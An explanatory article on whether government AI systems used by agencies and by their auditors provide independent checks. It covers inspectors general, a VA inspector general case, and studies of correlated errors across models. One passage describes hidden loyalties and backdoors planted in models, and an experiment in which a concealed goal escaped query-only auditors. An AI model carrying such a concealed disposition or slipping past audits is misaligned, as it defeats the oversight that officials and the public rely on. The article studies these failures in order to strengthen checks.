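# Separation of powers among government AI systems that check one another

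## How governments check themselves and where AI now takes part

Separation of powers divides a government's authority among offices that can resist one another, so that no office is the only judge of its own conduct. Besides the familiar division between legislature, executive and courts, most states maintain oversight bodies that examine other public institutions, including audit offices, inspectors general and the courts themselves. The agencies they examine now use AI to sort claims, summarise medical records and draft letters, and some oversight bodies have begun to use AI for part of their examinations. Both sides often buy from the same few companies, and when they do, it is not obvious that the oversight body's system is much of a check on the agency's.

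The best-known argument for dividing power is in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 defending the proposed US constitution, probably by James Madison, though Alexander Hamilton also claimed it. Madison did not trust written boundaries between offices to hold by themselves. He thought each office needs the "necessary constitutional means, and personal motives, to resist encroachments of the others". The means are legal powers, such as a veto. The motives come from tying officials' own interests to the rights of their office, so that judges, for example, want to resist a president who tries to take over the courts' work.

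Madison argued that the members of one office should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and that they should not depend on another office for their pay, since otherwise their independence "would be merely nominal". As an exception, he allowed other officials to appoint judges, because permanent tenure soon ends a judge's sense of obligation to whoever made the appointment. He thought the legislature would overpower the other branches, so he proposed dividing it into two chambers with different modes of election and "different principles of action", as little connected as their common work allows. The same reasoning applies to AI tools. A model has no career and no pride in its office, so the motive to check other offices must come from the officials who use it, while the model can increase or reduce their means of doing so.

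### Three kinds of check

In the United States, an inspector general is an official inside a department who audits and investigates it. The Inspector General Act of 1978 created 12 of these posts, and 70 now exist under various laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Under the Act, an inspector general can read the department's records directly, issue subpoenas, hire staff independently, and open audits that the department's head cannot stop, except in some cases on national security grounds. Their reports go to both the department's head and Congress.

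Inspectors general gain expertise by working inside the departments they examine, but by Madison's rules the arrangement is fragile. The president appoints half of the 70 with the Senate's consent, and the heads of the bodies they examine appoint the other half. Congress must usually get 30 days' notice and a substantive reason before an inspector general is removed. Early in his second term, President Trump removed 18 without that notice. A court agreed that the removals were improper but declined at that early stage of the case to reinstate anyone, because the president could give notice and remove them again. Inspectors general can also lose access to records. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that the Homeland Security inspector general told congressional committees that the department had revoked or denied access to at least eight databases.

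A national audit office stands outside the departments it examines and usually answers to parliament; auditors call such a body a supreme audit institution. The American one is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), part of the legislative branch, which also writes the auditing standards, independence rules included, that inspectors general follow in their audits. Its head serves a single term of 15 years, longer than any president can expect to serve, and only Congress can cut the term short, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for cause. CREW's *The changing of GAO’s guard*, from a watchdog group in Washington, describes these protections and also the gap in them: the president picks the nominee. Until now presidents have chosen from a list that a bipartisan congressional commission draws up. In November 2026 President Trump picked Eric Ueland, the deputy director of the White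 House budget office, and a Senate aide said that the choice had bypassed the bipartisan process, according to Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*. Ueland has vowed to oversee the administration all the same, as Heckman and Newhouse (2026) reported under the headline *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*

Courts have the strongest remedy because they can void a decision, while auditors can only recommend changes. But courts also have the narrowest view. A court must wait until somebody sues, and then it mostly examines whether the agency followed the right procedure and gave reasons that its own records support. Judges rarely redo the technical work because they lack the time, staff and training. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a legal scholar's history of how American courts have coped with expert agencies, quotes Justice John Paul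 Stevens during the deliberations over a case on air pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

### AI on both sides

The agencies' use of AI is fairly well documented. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the White House budget office's inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. About half of them, 1,818, were deployed or being piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies rated 445 uses as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, some of which involve software that summarises clinical data. Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 entries and Anthropic's Claude in 25. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report, so the true total is higher.

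Much less is on record about how the overseers use AI. GAO has told Congress that it will use AI more in its own work. Inspectors general have an obvious reason to do the same, since the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department now has over 19 percent fewer staff than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished*. Congressional staff mostly use the same commercial chatbots as the public.

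When a government office buys an AI tool, it usually gets parts from several companies. One company makes the base model, the large trained model that reads and writes text. Only a handful of firms make the leading ones. A cloud company runs the model on its computers and rents out access. A product company adds the screens, the standing instructions, the connection to the office's files and sometimes extra training for a particular job. A reseller may hold the government contract and pass the order along. One company can fill several of these roles, and "vendor" can refer to a company in any of them.

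A government contract may name only the product being bought, not the AI model underneath it. In a hypothetical case, a labour department buys ClaimSort, which reads applications for unemployment benefit and recommends which to refuse. The department's auditor buys AuditLens, from another firm through another reseller, to reread the refusals and flag the doubtful ones. The products look different, run on different clouds and have no invoice items in common. But both firms rent the same base model, so the same model reads each refused claim twice, possibly without anyone in either office noticing.

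### What a shared supplier does to a check

Suppose the base model misreads one kind of payslip, taking holiday pay for ordinary wages. ClaimSort refuses the claim, AuditLens misreads the payslip in the same way, and the refusal stands. Correlated errors are mistakes that two systems make on the same cases more often than chance would predict. A joint miss is a case that the agency's system gets wrong and the overseer's system fails to flag. Suppose ClaimSort gets 50 decisions in 1,000 wrong. If AuditLens misses one error in ten, 5 wrong decisions stand. If it misses six in ten, because most of the errors come from payslips that both products misread, 30 stand. AuditLens could still score 90 percent in a trial on mistakes from some other source, so a good general score is weak evidence of how well it checks ClaimSort. Experiments are needed to measure how far the errors of real models overlap.

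A common supplier can also change or withdraw both tools at once. Retraining can change which evidence drives a system's outputs without changing the overall approval rate. Caputo gives the example of a benefits model that relied on an applicant's work history before retraining and on medical evidence afterward. An auditor whose own tool stays fixed has some chance of noticing such a shift, but if the same update reaches both tools, the audit tool changes along with the system it is meant to check. Caputo would have agencies log changes to their systems and give notice of any that materially affect outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned. That helps, but an auditor would need the same log for the audit tool. Government Executive reports that the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance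 and autonomous weapons. A similar order against a model that both an agency and its auditor rely on would interrupt the agency's work and the audit at the same time.

Someone might also deliberately build in a bias. A hidden loyalty is a concealed disposition in a model to favour a particular person, company or office. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, distinguish it from a backdoor, which produces a specific covert action only when a set trigger appears, whereas a hidden loyalty operates whenever the model has an opportunity to act on it. In the invented case, a model loyal to one large employer might recommend refusing claims from people whom that employer had dismissed, and AuditLens, if it had the same loyalty, would pass the refusals. This is worse than an ordinary shared error in one respect, because whoever planted the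 loyalty chose where it would operate and may have chosen the cases that the check exists to catch. Dillingham and colleagues worry most about the executive branch, which awards contracts to the developers, licenses chip exports and enforces antitrust law. However, their technical evidence comes from models that researchers had deliberately tampered with, and they point to no such loyalty in a system that a government uses.

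Finally, the auditor may depend on the supplier for the evidence needed to judge its product. Anyone with an account has query-only access, which means they can put questions to a model and read its answers. Inside access means being able to examine the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), training data or source code, and usually only the developer can grant it. In an experiment that Dillingham and colleagues describe, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. The auditors who had the weights and training data found it, while the team limited to queries did not. The federal government's own testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with developers, a dependence that Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* criticises. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*,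 points out that the White House's December 2025 purchasing memo on biased AI allows vendors to evaluate themselves. An auditor who also relies on the supplier's model has a further reason to be lenient, since the audit office could lose its own tools in a dispute.

### The case for AI auditors, and the doubts

Alan Shark, a specialist in public-sector technology, argues in the Route Fifty commentary *AI auditing AI* that human reviewers cannot check AI systems alone because the systems are too complex, too fast and too numerous. An AI auditor can review millions of outputs, compare results across demographic groups, generate thousands of difficult test cases and flag problems while a system is still running.

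Caputo makes a more ambitious case from the history of administrative law. As government grew more technical, courts and legislators lost the ability to judge whether a decision was right, and fell back on asking whether the agency had followed the steps. The steps then piled up. A recent revision of one air-quality standard changed a single number, and it took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. If AI makes a record of that size cheap to question, a congressional aide could ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate and how the result moves under others. Oversight could then return, in part, to the substance. Caputo also sees an advantage in correcting machines. Overturning one official's decision on appeal does little for the next thousand cases, whereas a correction to a shared system reaches all of them. (So does an uncorrected fault, which is the trouble with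 sharing.)

Both supporters have reservations. Shark asks who audits the auditor, and expects some managers to trust "AI-certified AI" without looking further. Caputo warns of "infrastructural capture", in which vendors that build and control administrative systems gain leverage over the agencies that depend on them. The proposed defences are audit rights in contracts, the ability to change suppliers, in-house expertise and, for core functions, publicly developed systems. Dillingham and colleagues fear that a few developers could steer many offices by making small changes to their models' priorities. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes furthest, arguing that some AI systems already act as centres of power in their own right and that checks and balances should apply to them as they do to states and companies. Madison's point about salaries applies even if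 one rejects that view, because an office can lose its independence to whoever supplies what it cannot work without, which now includes software.

The argument from volume is sound, but checking more decisions does not catch errors that both systems miss. AuditLens can reread all 1,000 decisions every night and still miss the same 30 errors. A person who rereads a random 100 would come across about three of them, and three payslips misread in the same way may be enough to reveal the pattern. The person has to open the payslips, though, because a reviewer who sees only the tool's summary will repeat its mistake. Karanicolas (2024) cautions in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a federal advisory body on administrative procedure, that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful.

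## Veterans Affairs: inspectors and hospitals using the same chatbot

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, and the VA Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) inspects them. In a 2026 report, the office criticised how VA let clinicians use two AI chatbots. The inspectors disclosed in an appendix that they had used one of the two, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, to go through their own evidence. This resembles the arrangement of ClaimSort and AuditLens, except that everyone involved can see the product's name.

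### The warning of January 2026

VA has approved two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Copilot Chat, for work with patient information. The department built VA GPT and provides Copilot Chat to all staff. A clinician pastes in clinical material, such as the transcript of a visit, and adds a prompt, such as a request for a visit note. The clinician can then copy the chatbot's draft into the patient's electronic record.

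The inspector general's healthcare inspectors opened a national review of these tools on 14 October 2025. A government shutdown halted the work for more than three weeks. The team was still conducting interviews when it decided to report one urgent finding before completing the review. It used a preliminary result advisory memorandum, a format the inspector general's office had introduced that autumn to get such findings to hospitals early (VA OIG, 2025).

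VA OIG published the memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 15 January. Its main finding was that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the part of the department that treats patients, had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The department's chief AI officer and the acting director of a National AI Institute, which had a staff of three, ran VHA's AI work through an informal partnership. Neither had coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety before giving the chatbots to clinicians. The inspectors warned that a chatbot can produce false statements or leave things out, and that either may affect diagnosis and treatment. They described no patient who had been harmed. VA replied that its clinicians use AI only as a support tool, according to a statement quoted in FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient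 Safety Risks from AI Use*.

### What the full report found

The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on 11 June. A psychologist led the team, which also had a social worker, a lawyer and a physician. They read policies, internal messages and minutes, and interviewed leaders in the health service and the technology office. In describing their method, they don't mention comparing AI-drafted notes with the visits the notes describe, so the report provides evidence about missing safeguards but little about how often the chatbots make errors at VA.

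For error rates, the inspectors relied on an outside study of AI-written clinical notes by Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025). About 1.5 percent of the output was false or fabricated, and 44 percent of those errors were major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or management if uncorrected. Omissions were more common, at 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, but only 17 percent of them were major. It is unknown whether VA's tools do better or worse.

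VA could not tell the inspectors how many clinicians use the chatbots for patient care. The best evidence came from an app that two employees had built for sharing prompts. The inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical: 56 for drafting notes, 17 for summarising a patient's care and 6 for other purposes. These prompts show what staff want the tools for, but not how often they use them, since each prompt may have been used once or a thousand times and people who share prompts are probably keener than most. Some news outlets reported more than 15,000 users. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) infers that this number came from adding together the active users of two online discussion sites, 10,997 and 4,835. Those users were discussing AI and may not have used it on patients.

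The inspectors' best argument is a comparison with Ambient AI Scribe, a tool the health service is piloting that listens to a visit and drafts the note. VA classes the Scribe as high-impact, the federal label for AI that serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with significant effects on, among other things, health and safety. AI with this label must have testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a route for appeals and consultation with users. More than half of VA's 367 listed uses of AI carry the label, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). VA did not apply it to VA GPT or Copilot Chat, although most of the clinical prompts in the sample were requests for much the same work as the Scribe does.

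VA's leaders told the inspectors that the chatbots were like search engines and that responsibility lay with the user. VA OIG called the comparison flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chatbot writes something new, which may then become part of a medical record. One AI leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". White House policy gave this position some support, since the budget-office memo that defines high-impact AI also tells agencies to remove needless bureaucratic requirements. A general chatbot is also harder to test than an AI scribe, because a scribe does one thing while a chatbot does whatever the user types. That seems a reason to test the common uses, such as drafting notes, rather than skip testing altogether.

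The inspectors also searched the system in which VA staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year. They found no mention of AI, but that is not reassuring, because the system had no category for AI and nobody can tell afterwards which records a chatbot drafted. A safety manager who reports a wrong dose may never learn that the mistake began in an AI summary.

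### Three recommendations

The inspectors made three recommendations to the head of the health service. The first was to define which clinical uses of general-purpose chatbots are allowed and who oversees them. The second was to evaluate whether the Scribe's safeguards should apply to the chatbots. The third was to add AI risks to the existing patient-safety programmes and train staff to report them. VA agreed to the first "in principle" and to the other two outright, and set April 2027 as the target for all three. It promised guidance requiring performance checks before use, monitoring afterward and penalties for misuse. In reply to the second recommendation, VA offered quality checks for the chatbots but did not commit to classifying them as high-impact.

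The January memorandum had already led to some changes. Patient-safety staff gained a seat on the health service's AI assessment subcommittee, and VA began work on an AI category for the error-reporting system it shares with the Defense Health Agency. VA's own patient-safety centre had asked for that category in 2025 and got no formal decision, whereas the inspectors got work started despite having no power to order it. This progress may not last. Bureaucracy Times points out that by November, with the deadline still months away, both the under secretary who signed VA's reply and the department's chief AI officer had left or announced their departure.

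### How the inspectors use Copilot Chat

The team disclosed in the method appendix of the June report that it had used Copilot Chat to go through its evidence, including interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire answers and the inspectors' own physical observations. The prompts were standardised, reviewed by colleagues and evaluated. The team then "confirmed fidelity of the generated output to the source material", revised the draft and accepted responsibility for everything in it. The report cites original material and never AI output.

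*VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) brought the practice to wider notice that September. On 12 November VA OIG published *Overview of Involuntary Mental Health Holds at VHA Facilities*, a national review of how hospitals handle patients they confine against their will. The inspectors used Copilot Chat to review inspection data for that report too, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Tracks Involuntary Mental Health Holds on Spreadsheets* (2026). VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) describes other AI tools that transcribe and summarise recorded interviews. One system could therefore transcribe an interview and another process the text before an inspector looks at the result, though the office does not describe how the tools are used together.

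The inspectors have a lot to read, and a tool that sorts it by topic leaves them more time for the parts that need judgment. For the review of holds, they had answers from well over a hundred facilities and policy documents from 119. The inspector general's office as a whole published 195 reports with 750 recommendations in the latest twelve months, by its own count.

The inspectors do not treat their own use of AI as high-impact because, they say, their teams do not use it as the principal basis for decisions or actions. VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* page lists no high-impact uses as of November 2025. This reasoning is uncomfortably close to what VA said about its clinicians, who also use AI as a support tool and are responsible for the result. The cases differ in that the inspectors' prompts were reviewed, while VA does not curate its clinicians' prompts, and an error in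 a medical record can affect a patient the same day. But the inspectors criticised VA for relying on individual users without measuring how the tools perform, and their own disclosure neither gives an error rate for their tool nor explains how the prompts were evaluated.

### How an omission could pass both systems

This case is invented, and no such failure has been reported at VA. A veteran tells a clinician that he stopped taking his blood thinner two weeks ago because it gave him nosebleeds. The clinician pastes the transcript into Copilot Chat and asks for a note. The draft covers the patient's knee, his blood pressure and the next appointment, but leaves out the blood thinner. The clinician is running late and signs it.

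Some months later, an inspector checks whether the clinic follows up patients who stop taking their medicine, and has Copilot Chat summarise a batch of notes. (The disclosure does not mention medical records, so the example assumes that they count as "documents".) The summary of this visit mentions no problem with medication. The inspector then compares the summary with the note, as the disclosure describes, and finds no discrepancy, because the summary accurately repeats the note's error.

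So far, it makes no difference that both sides used the same product. Any company's model would have missed the blood thinner, and so would a careful person reading the note, because the note left that fact out. The inspector needs evidence from outside the note. Pharmacy records might show that the patient had stopped collecting the drug, or the inspector could ask him. If the clinic kept the transcript, the inspector could draft a new note from it and compare the two. Auditors call this re-performance, which means redoing the work from the original records instead of reviewing the agency's result. It is expensive, and VA's inspector could not limit it to AI-drafted notes because no label distinguishes them.

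The shared product matters once the inspector also gives the transcript to Copilot Chat. Suppose the patient mentioned the nosebleeds in passing. A model that missed the remark the first time may miss it again. At the rate quoted above, 35 of every 1,000 sentences that belonged in the notes would be left out. A second tool with the same omission rate would miss about one of those 35 if its errors were unrelated to the first tool's, and all of them if its errors were identical. The same model with a different instruction will probably fall somewhere between, and experiments are needed to find out where.

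The human check could still catch the model's errors, depending on whether the inspector starts from the summary or the transcript. An inspector who checks each sentence of the summary against the transcript will catch anything the model made up, but not what it omitted, because an omission leaves no sentence to check. To catch the missing blood thinner, the inspector has to read the transcript first and then look for what the summary lacks, which takes about as long as working without the tool. "Confirmed fidelity" could describe either procedure. Reading a random sample of transcripts in full would be a reasonable compromise, and it would also give the office an omission rate to publish.

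In some of their other work, the inspectors avoid this problem entirely by going to look for themselves. VA OIG's *Mental Health Inspection of the VA Boston Healthcare System in Brockton, Massachusetts* (2026) reports that a team spent two days at the hospital and found safety hazards that staff had not documented, so no summary of the hospital's paperwork could have included them. If an inspector's observations are later put through a chatbot and it omits a hazard, the person who saw the hazard is well placed to notice.

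The review of involuntary holds shows the difference too. Ninety-five percent of the facilities with a local policy told the inspectors that it agreed with state law, and Bureaucracy Times notes that the inspectors did not check. A perfect summary of those answers would still be a summary of what hospitals believe about themselves. On another point the inspectors did check. VA said that regional mental health officers had attested by September 2025 that every facility had named a contact person and an alternate for involuntary commitments. When the inspectors looked in April 2026, only 79 facilities, or 57 percent, had both. (The office nonetheless closed its recommendation on the day it published the report, according to VA OIG's *All Reports* page, because VA had by then reported the work complete.)

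### Whose computers hold the evidence

The June report's footnotes suggest that the inspectors keep files on the same VA host for SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, as the team whose work they were reviewing. Two footnotes cite a VA document on risk management, with an address that leads to an inspection folder called "Document Requests" on a site with the inspector general's initials in its name. Another footnote cites a page on that host by the team under review, which works for the chief AI officer.

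In Microsoft's cloud, a host name like this normally belongs to a single customer account, whose administrators can manage the sites within it. The footnotes therefore suggest that the inspectors keep at least some material in an account they share with the department. The footnotes do not show who the administrators are, and the inspector general may control its own part of the account, with separate permissions and a record of everyone who opens a file. The cited document was not sensitive, since the inspectors had obtained it from VA. A transcript in which an employee criticises a manager would be sensitive, but the footnotes do not show where the office stores such transcripts or whether the inspectors' Copilot Chat runs in the same account.

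A shared account would not be improper, because the Inspector General Act requires each department to give its inspector general office space, equipment and communications services. That arrangement made sense for desks and telephones, but AI tools can change after they are provided. At the time of the review, Copilot Chat could not search the web, and the health service has since reported that it can. If inspectors and clinicians share a configuration, a change like that also alters the inspectors' tool, and prompts they evaluated under the old settings may behave differently. It would help if the inspector general's office said who can change those settings and whether it repeats its evaluation after a change.

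### The inspector general's own position

Far more law covers the person who leads the office. On 24 January 2025, President Trump removed Michael Missal, the VA inspector general since 2016, and other inspectors general without notice. A month later, David Case testified to Congress as acting inspector general (VA OIG, 2025). Missal and seven others who had been removed sued, and in September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the removals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

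By then the Senate had confirmed a successor, Cheryl Mason, who had earlier led the VA board that hears veterans' appeals and had worked in 2025 as an adviser to the VA secretary. Choosing an inspector general from the secretary's own staff departs sharply from Madison's rule on appointments. Even so, the office published both the January warning and the June report under Mason, and both were unflattering to VA's leaders. That is decent evidence that the office could still criticise the department's AI in public, but weaker evidence of its freedom in general, because outsiders cannot see the reviews that an inspector general decides not to open.

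The removal rules also protect only against the removal of the inspector general. The president must notify Congress before dismissing an inspector general, but the Act requires no notice when VA or Microsoft changes the software inspectors use to read their evidence.

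## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

When an agency's system gets a case wrong, the auditor's system can catch the mistake only by getting the same case right. How often that happens depends on how accurate each system is and how much their errors overlap. Engineers have been measuring this overlap since the 1980s, first in human-written programs and more recently in language models.

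### The arithmetic of joint misses

Suppose the agency's system and the auditor's system each decide whether to grant or refuse the same benefit claims, and the auditor's staff look into every claim on which the two differ. The agency's system is wrong on a fraction p of the claims and the auditor's on a fraction q. If the errors are unrelated, the auditor's system is also wrong on a fraction q of the claims that the agency's system got wrong, so both are wrong on a fraction pq of all claims. With p = q = 0.1, that is 0.01, or 1 percent.

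If the errors are related, the overlap is larger than pq. Statisticians call the excess the covariance. Its size depends partly on how common errors are, so they divide it by the standard deviation of each system's errors to get the correlation r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 when both systems get exactly the same cases wrong. An event that happens with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Multiplying r by the two standard deviations recovers the excess, and adding pq gives the full formula:

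joint misses = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

With p = q = 0.1, the square root is √(0.09 × 0.09) = 0.09. At r = 0.5, both systems are wrong on 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent, of claims. At r = 1, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, or 10 percent. The auditor's tool decides 90 percent of claims correctly at every value of r, but it catches nine in ten of the agency's errors when r is 0, fewer than half when r is 0.5, and none when r is 1.

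Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this formula to language models that check one another. They point out that joint misses cannot exceed the error rate of the more accurate system. If one system is wrong 10 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, unrelated errors produce joint misses on 0.5 percent of cases, while complete overlap produces them on 5 percent. Accuracy scores alone therefore don't show how well the check works, since joint misses could be ten times as common as they would be if the errors were unrelated.

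The correlation between two models' errors does not have to be high to undermine a check. If AuditLens is wrong on a tenth of all claims, a correlation of 0.38 is enough for it to miss 30 of ClaimSort's 50 errors, as in the earlier example.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two systems can both be wrong but give different answers. Someone may notice the disagreement, so some of the experiments count only the cases where both systems give the same wrong answer.

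### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers designing software for aircraft and nuclear reactors were the first to ask whether separately written programs make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Supporters expected the versions to fail independently, in which case two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs would both fail on the same run only once in a million.

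Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each got a different set so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

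Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reworks the figures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

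Some of the common faults were ordinary slips in reasoning, made at points in the problem where people tend to go wrong. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. These students had not copied from each other, and the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

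The paper started a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the problem was too small, that the students had worked too casually and that more testing would have removed most of the faults. They said that their own experiments had turned up few identical faults. Around 1990 the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had counted faults in the code but had not measured how often programs failed on the same input. Programs can fail together because of different faults. Meanwhile, a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, had also found that programs did not fail independently.

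Knight and Leveson had concluded that failures on this particular problem were not independent, so engineers should not estimate a system's reliability by multiplying failure rates together. Much of the dispute was about a claim they had not made, that extra versions were useless. In their data, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for groups of three, a large improvement but far smaller than independence would have given. A later paper co-written by one of the critics, Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still described fault correlation as "a debatable topic". Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs.

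In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment forty years later with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked each for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The choice of programming language made almost no difference. Shape of Code gives the number of joint failures within each language as 426, 424 and 424, so on at least 416 of the 429 inputs, two or more programs must have failed in each of the three languages.

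A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were difficult or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson, who used an earlier team's experience to clean up their specification, did not think it caused the shared failures in their experiment. An agency and its auditor also work from a common specification, the rules that determine who is entitled to a benefit. If a rule is badly drafted, two unrelated systems may misread it in the same way, even if they come from different vendors.

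### Wrong answers that hundreds of models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in more than 350 language models. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford University (71 models) and one by the company Hugging Face (349 models). They then measured how often two models that both got a question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On the Stanford leaderboard, the average pair did so 60 percent of the time. Each question there had three wrong options, so models choosing at random among them would have agreed a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

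That baseline probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so even two unrelated students who both answer a question wrong will pick the same option more than a third of the time. Whether models share an error because of common training or because the question fools everyone matters less to an auditor than to someone studying how models work. The error does the same harm in both cases, although the remedy may differ.

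After allowing for other factors, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on the Stanford data. Sharing a base architecture, which they could check only on the Hugging Face data, added 7.6 points. More troublingly, the more accurate two models were, the more their remaining errors coincided, even when the models had different companies and architectures. On the Stanford data, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than 5 points, over twice the effect of sharing a company.

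Some pairs of models shared mistakes much more often than average. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which is a language model with vision added, gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99.8 percent of the time, and the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. An audit office that compared only supplier names would have assumed those two models were independent.

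The researchers then tested what happens when one model grades others, using the answers of each company's most accurate model as the answer key. The grader overstated the accuracy of less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflation was often worst for models from the grader's own company. Models more accurate than the grader scored too low because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. An auditor who grades an agency's older system with a newer model from the same vendor will probably overestimate the older system's accuracy.

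The last test simulated a job market. Twenty models rated résumés for job openings, and each employer interviewed the top quarter. If the employers' rankings were unrelated, the chance that all 20 would reject the same applicant would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. When each employer used a different model, around 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, so shared error cannot explain the whole gap. The test is still fairly close to the government case, because somebody whom ClaimSort refuses and AuditLens passes over has in effect applied to two similar models.

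Using a more diverse set of models did not always lead to better hiring in these simulations. Employers hired the best applicants when they all used the latest models. Those models made the same mistakes more often than randomly selected models did, but their greater accuracy made up for this.

### A measure that allows for accuracy

How similar are two models? The simplest measure is how often they give the same answer, but it mostly reflects how good they are. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions even if their errors are unrelated, simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, which removes this effect:

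CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Researchers calculate the observed agreement by multiplying the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging the sums over all questions. Under this measure, two models that are both nearly undecided count as similar, even if one leans slightly to A and the other slightly to B.

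The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same quality would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and n is the number of options, then

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × the average of 1/(n − 1)

The first part is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong, times the chance that they pick the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree.

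On four-option questions where each model puts all its probability on one answer, two models that are each 90 percent accurate have an expected agreement of 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. If they agree on 82 percent of questions, their CAPA is 0.04. Under the same conditions, two models that are each 60 percent accurate have an expected agreement of 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.413. If they agree on 70 percent, their CAPA is 0.49. The second pair agrees less often but makes far more of the same mistakes. For yes-or-no decisions by two equally accurate systems, CAPA equals the r in the joint-miss formula. With more options, CAPA is the better measure for an auditor because r counts two different wrong answers as a shared error.

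Earlier research had found that models used as judges tend to favour their own writing, so evaluators often left the judge out of the comparison. Goel and colleagues suspected that this was not enough. They had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, as measured by CAPA, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of that reflected the accuracy of the models being judged, but a significant correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent to 41).

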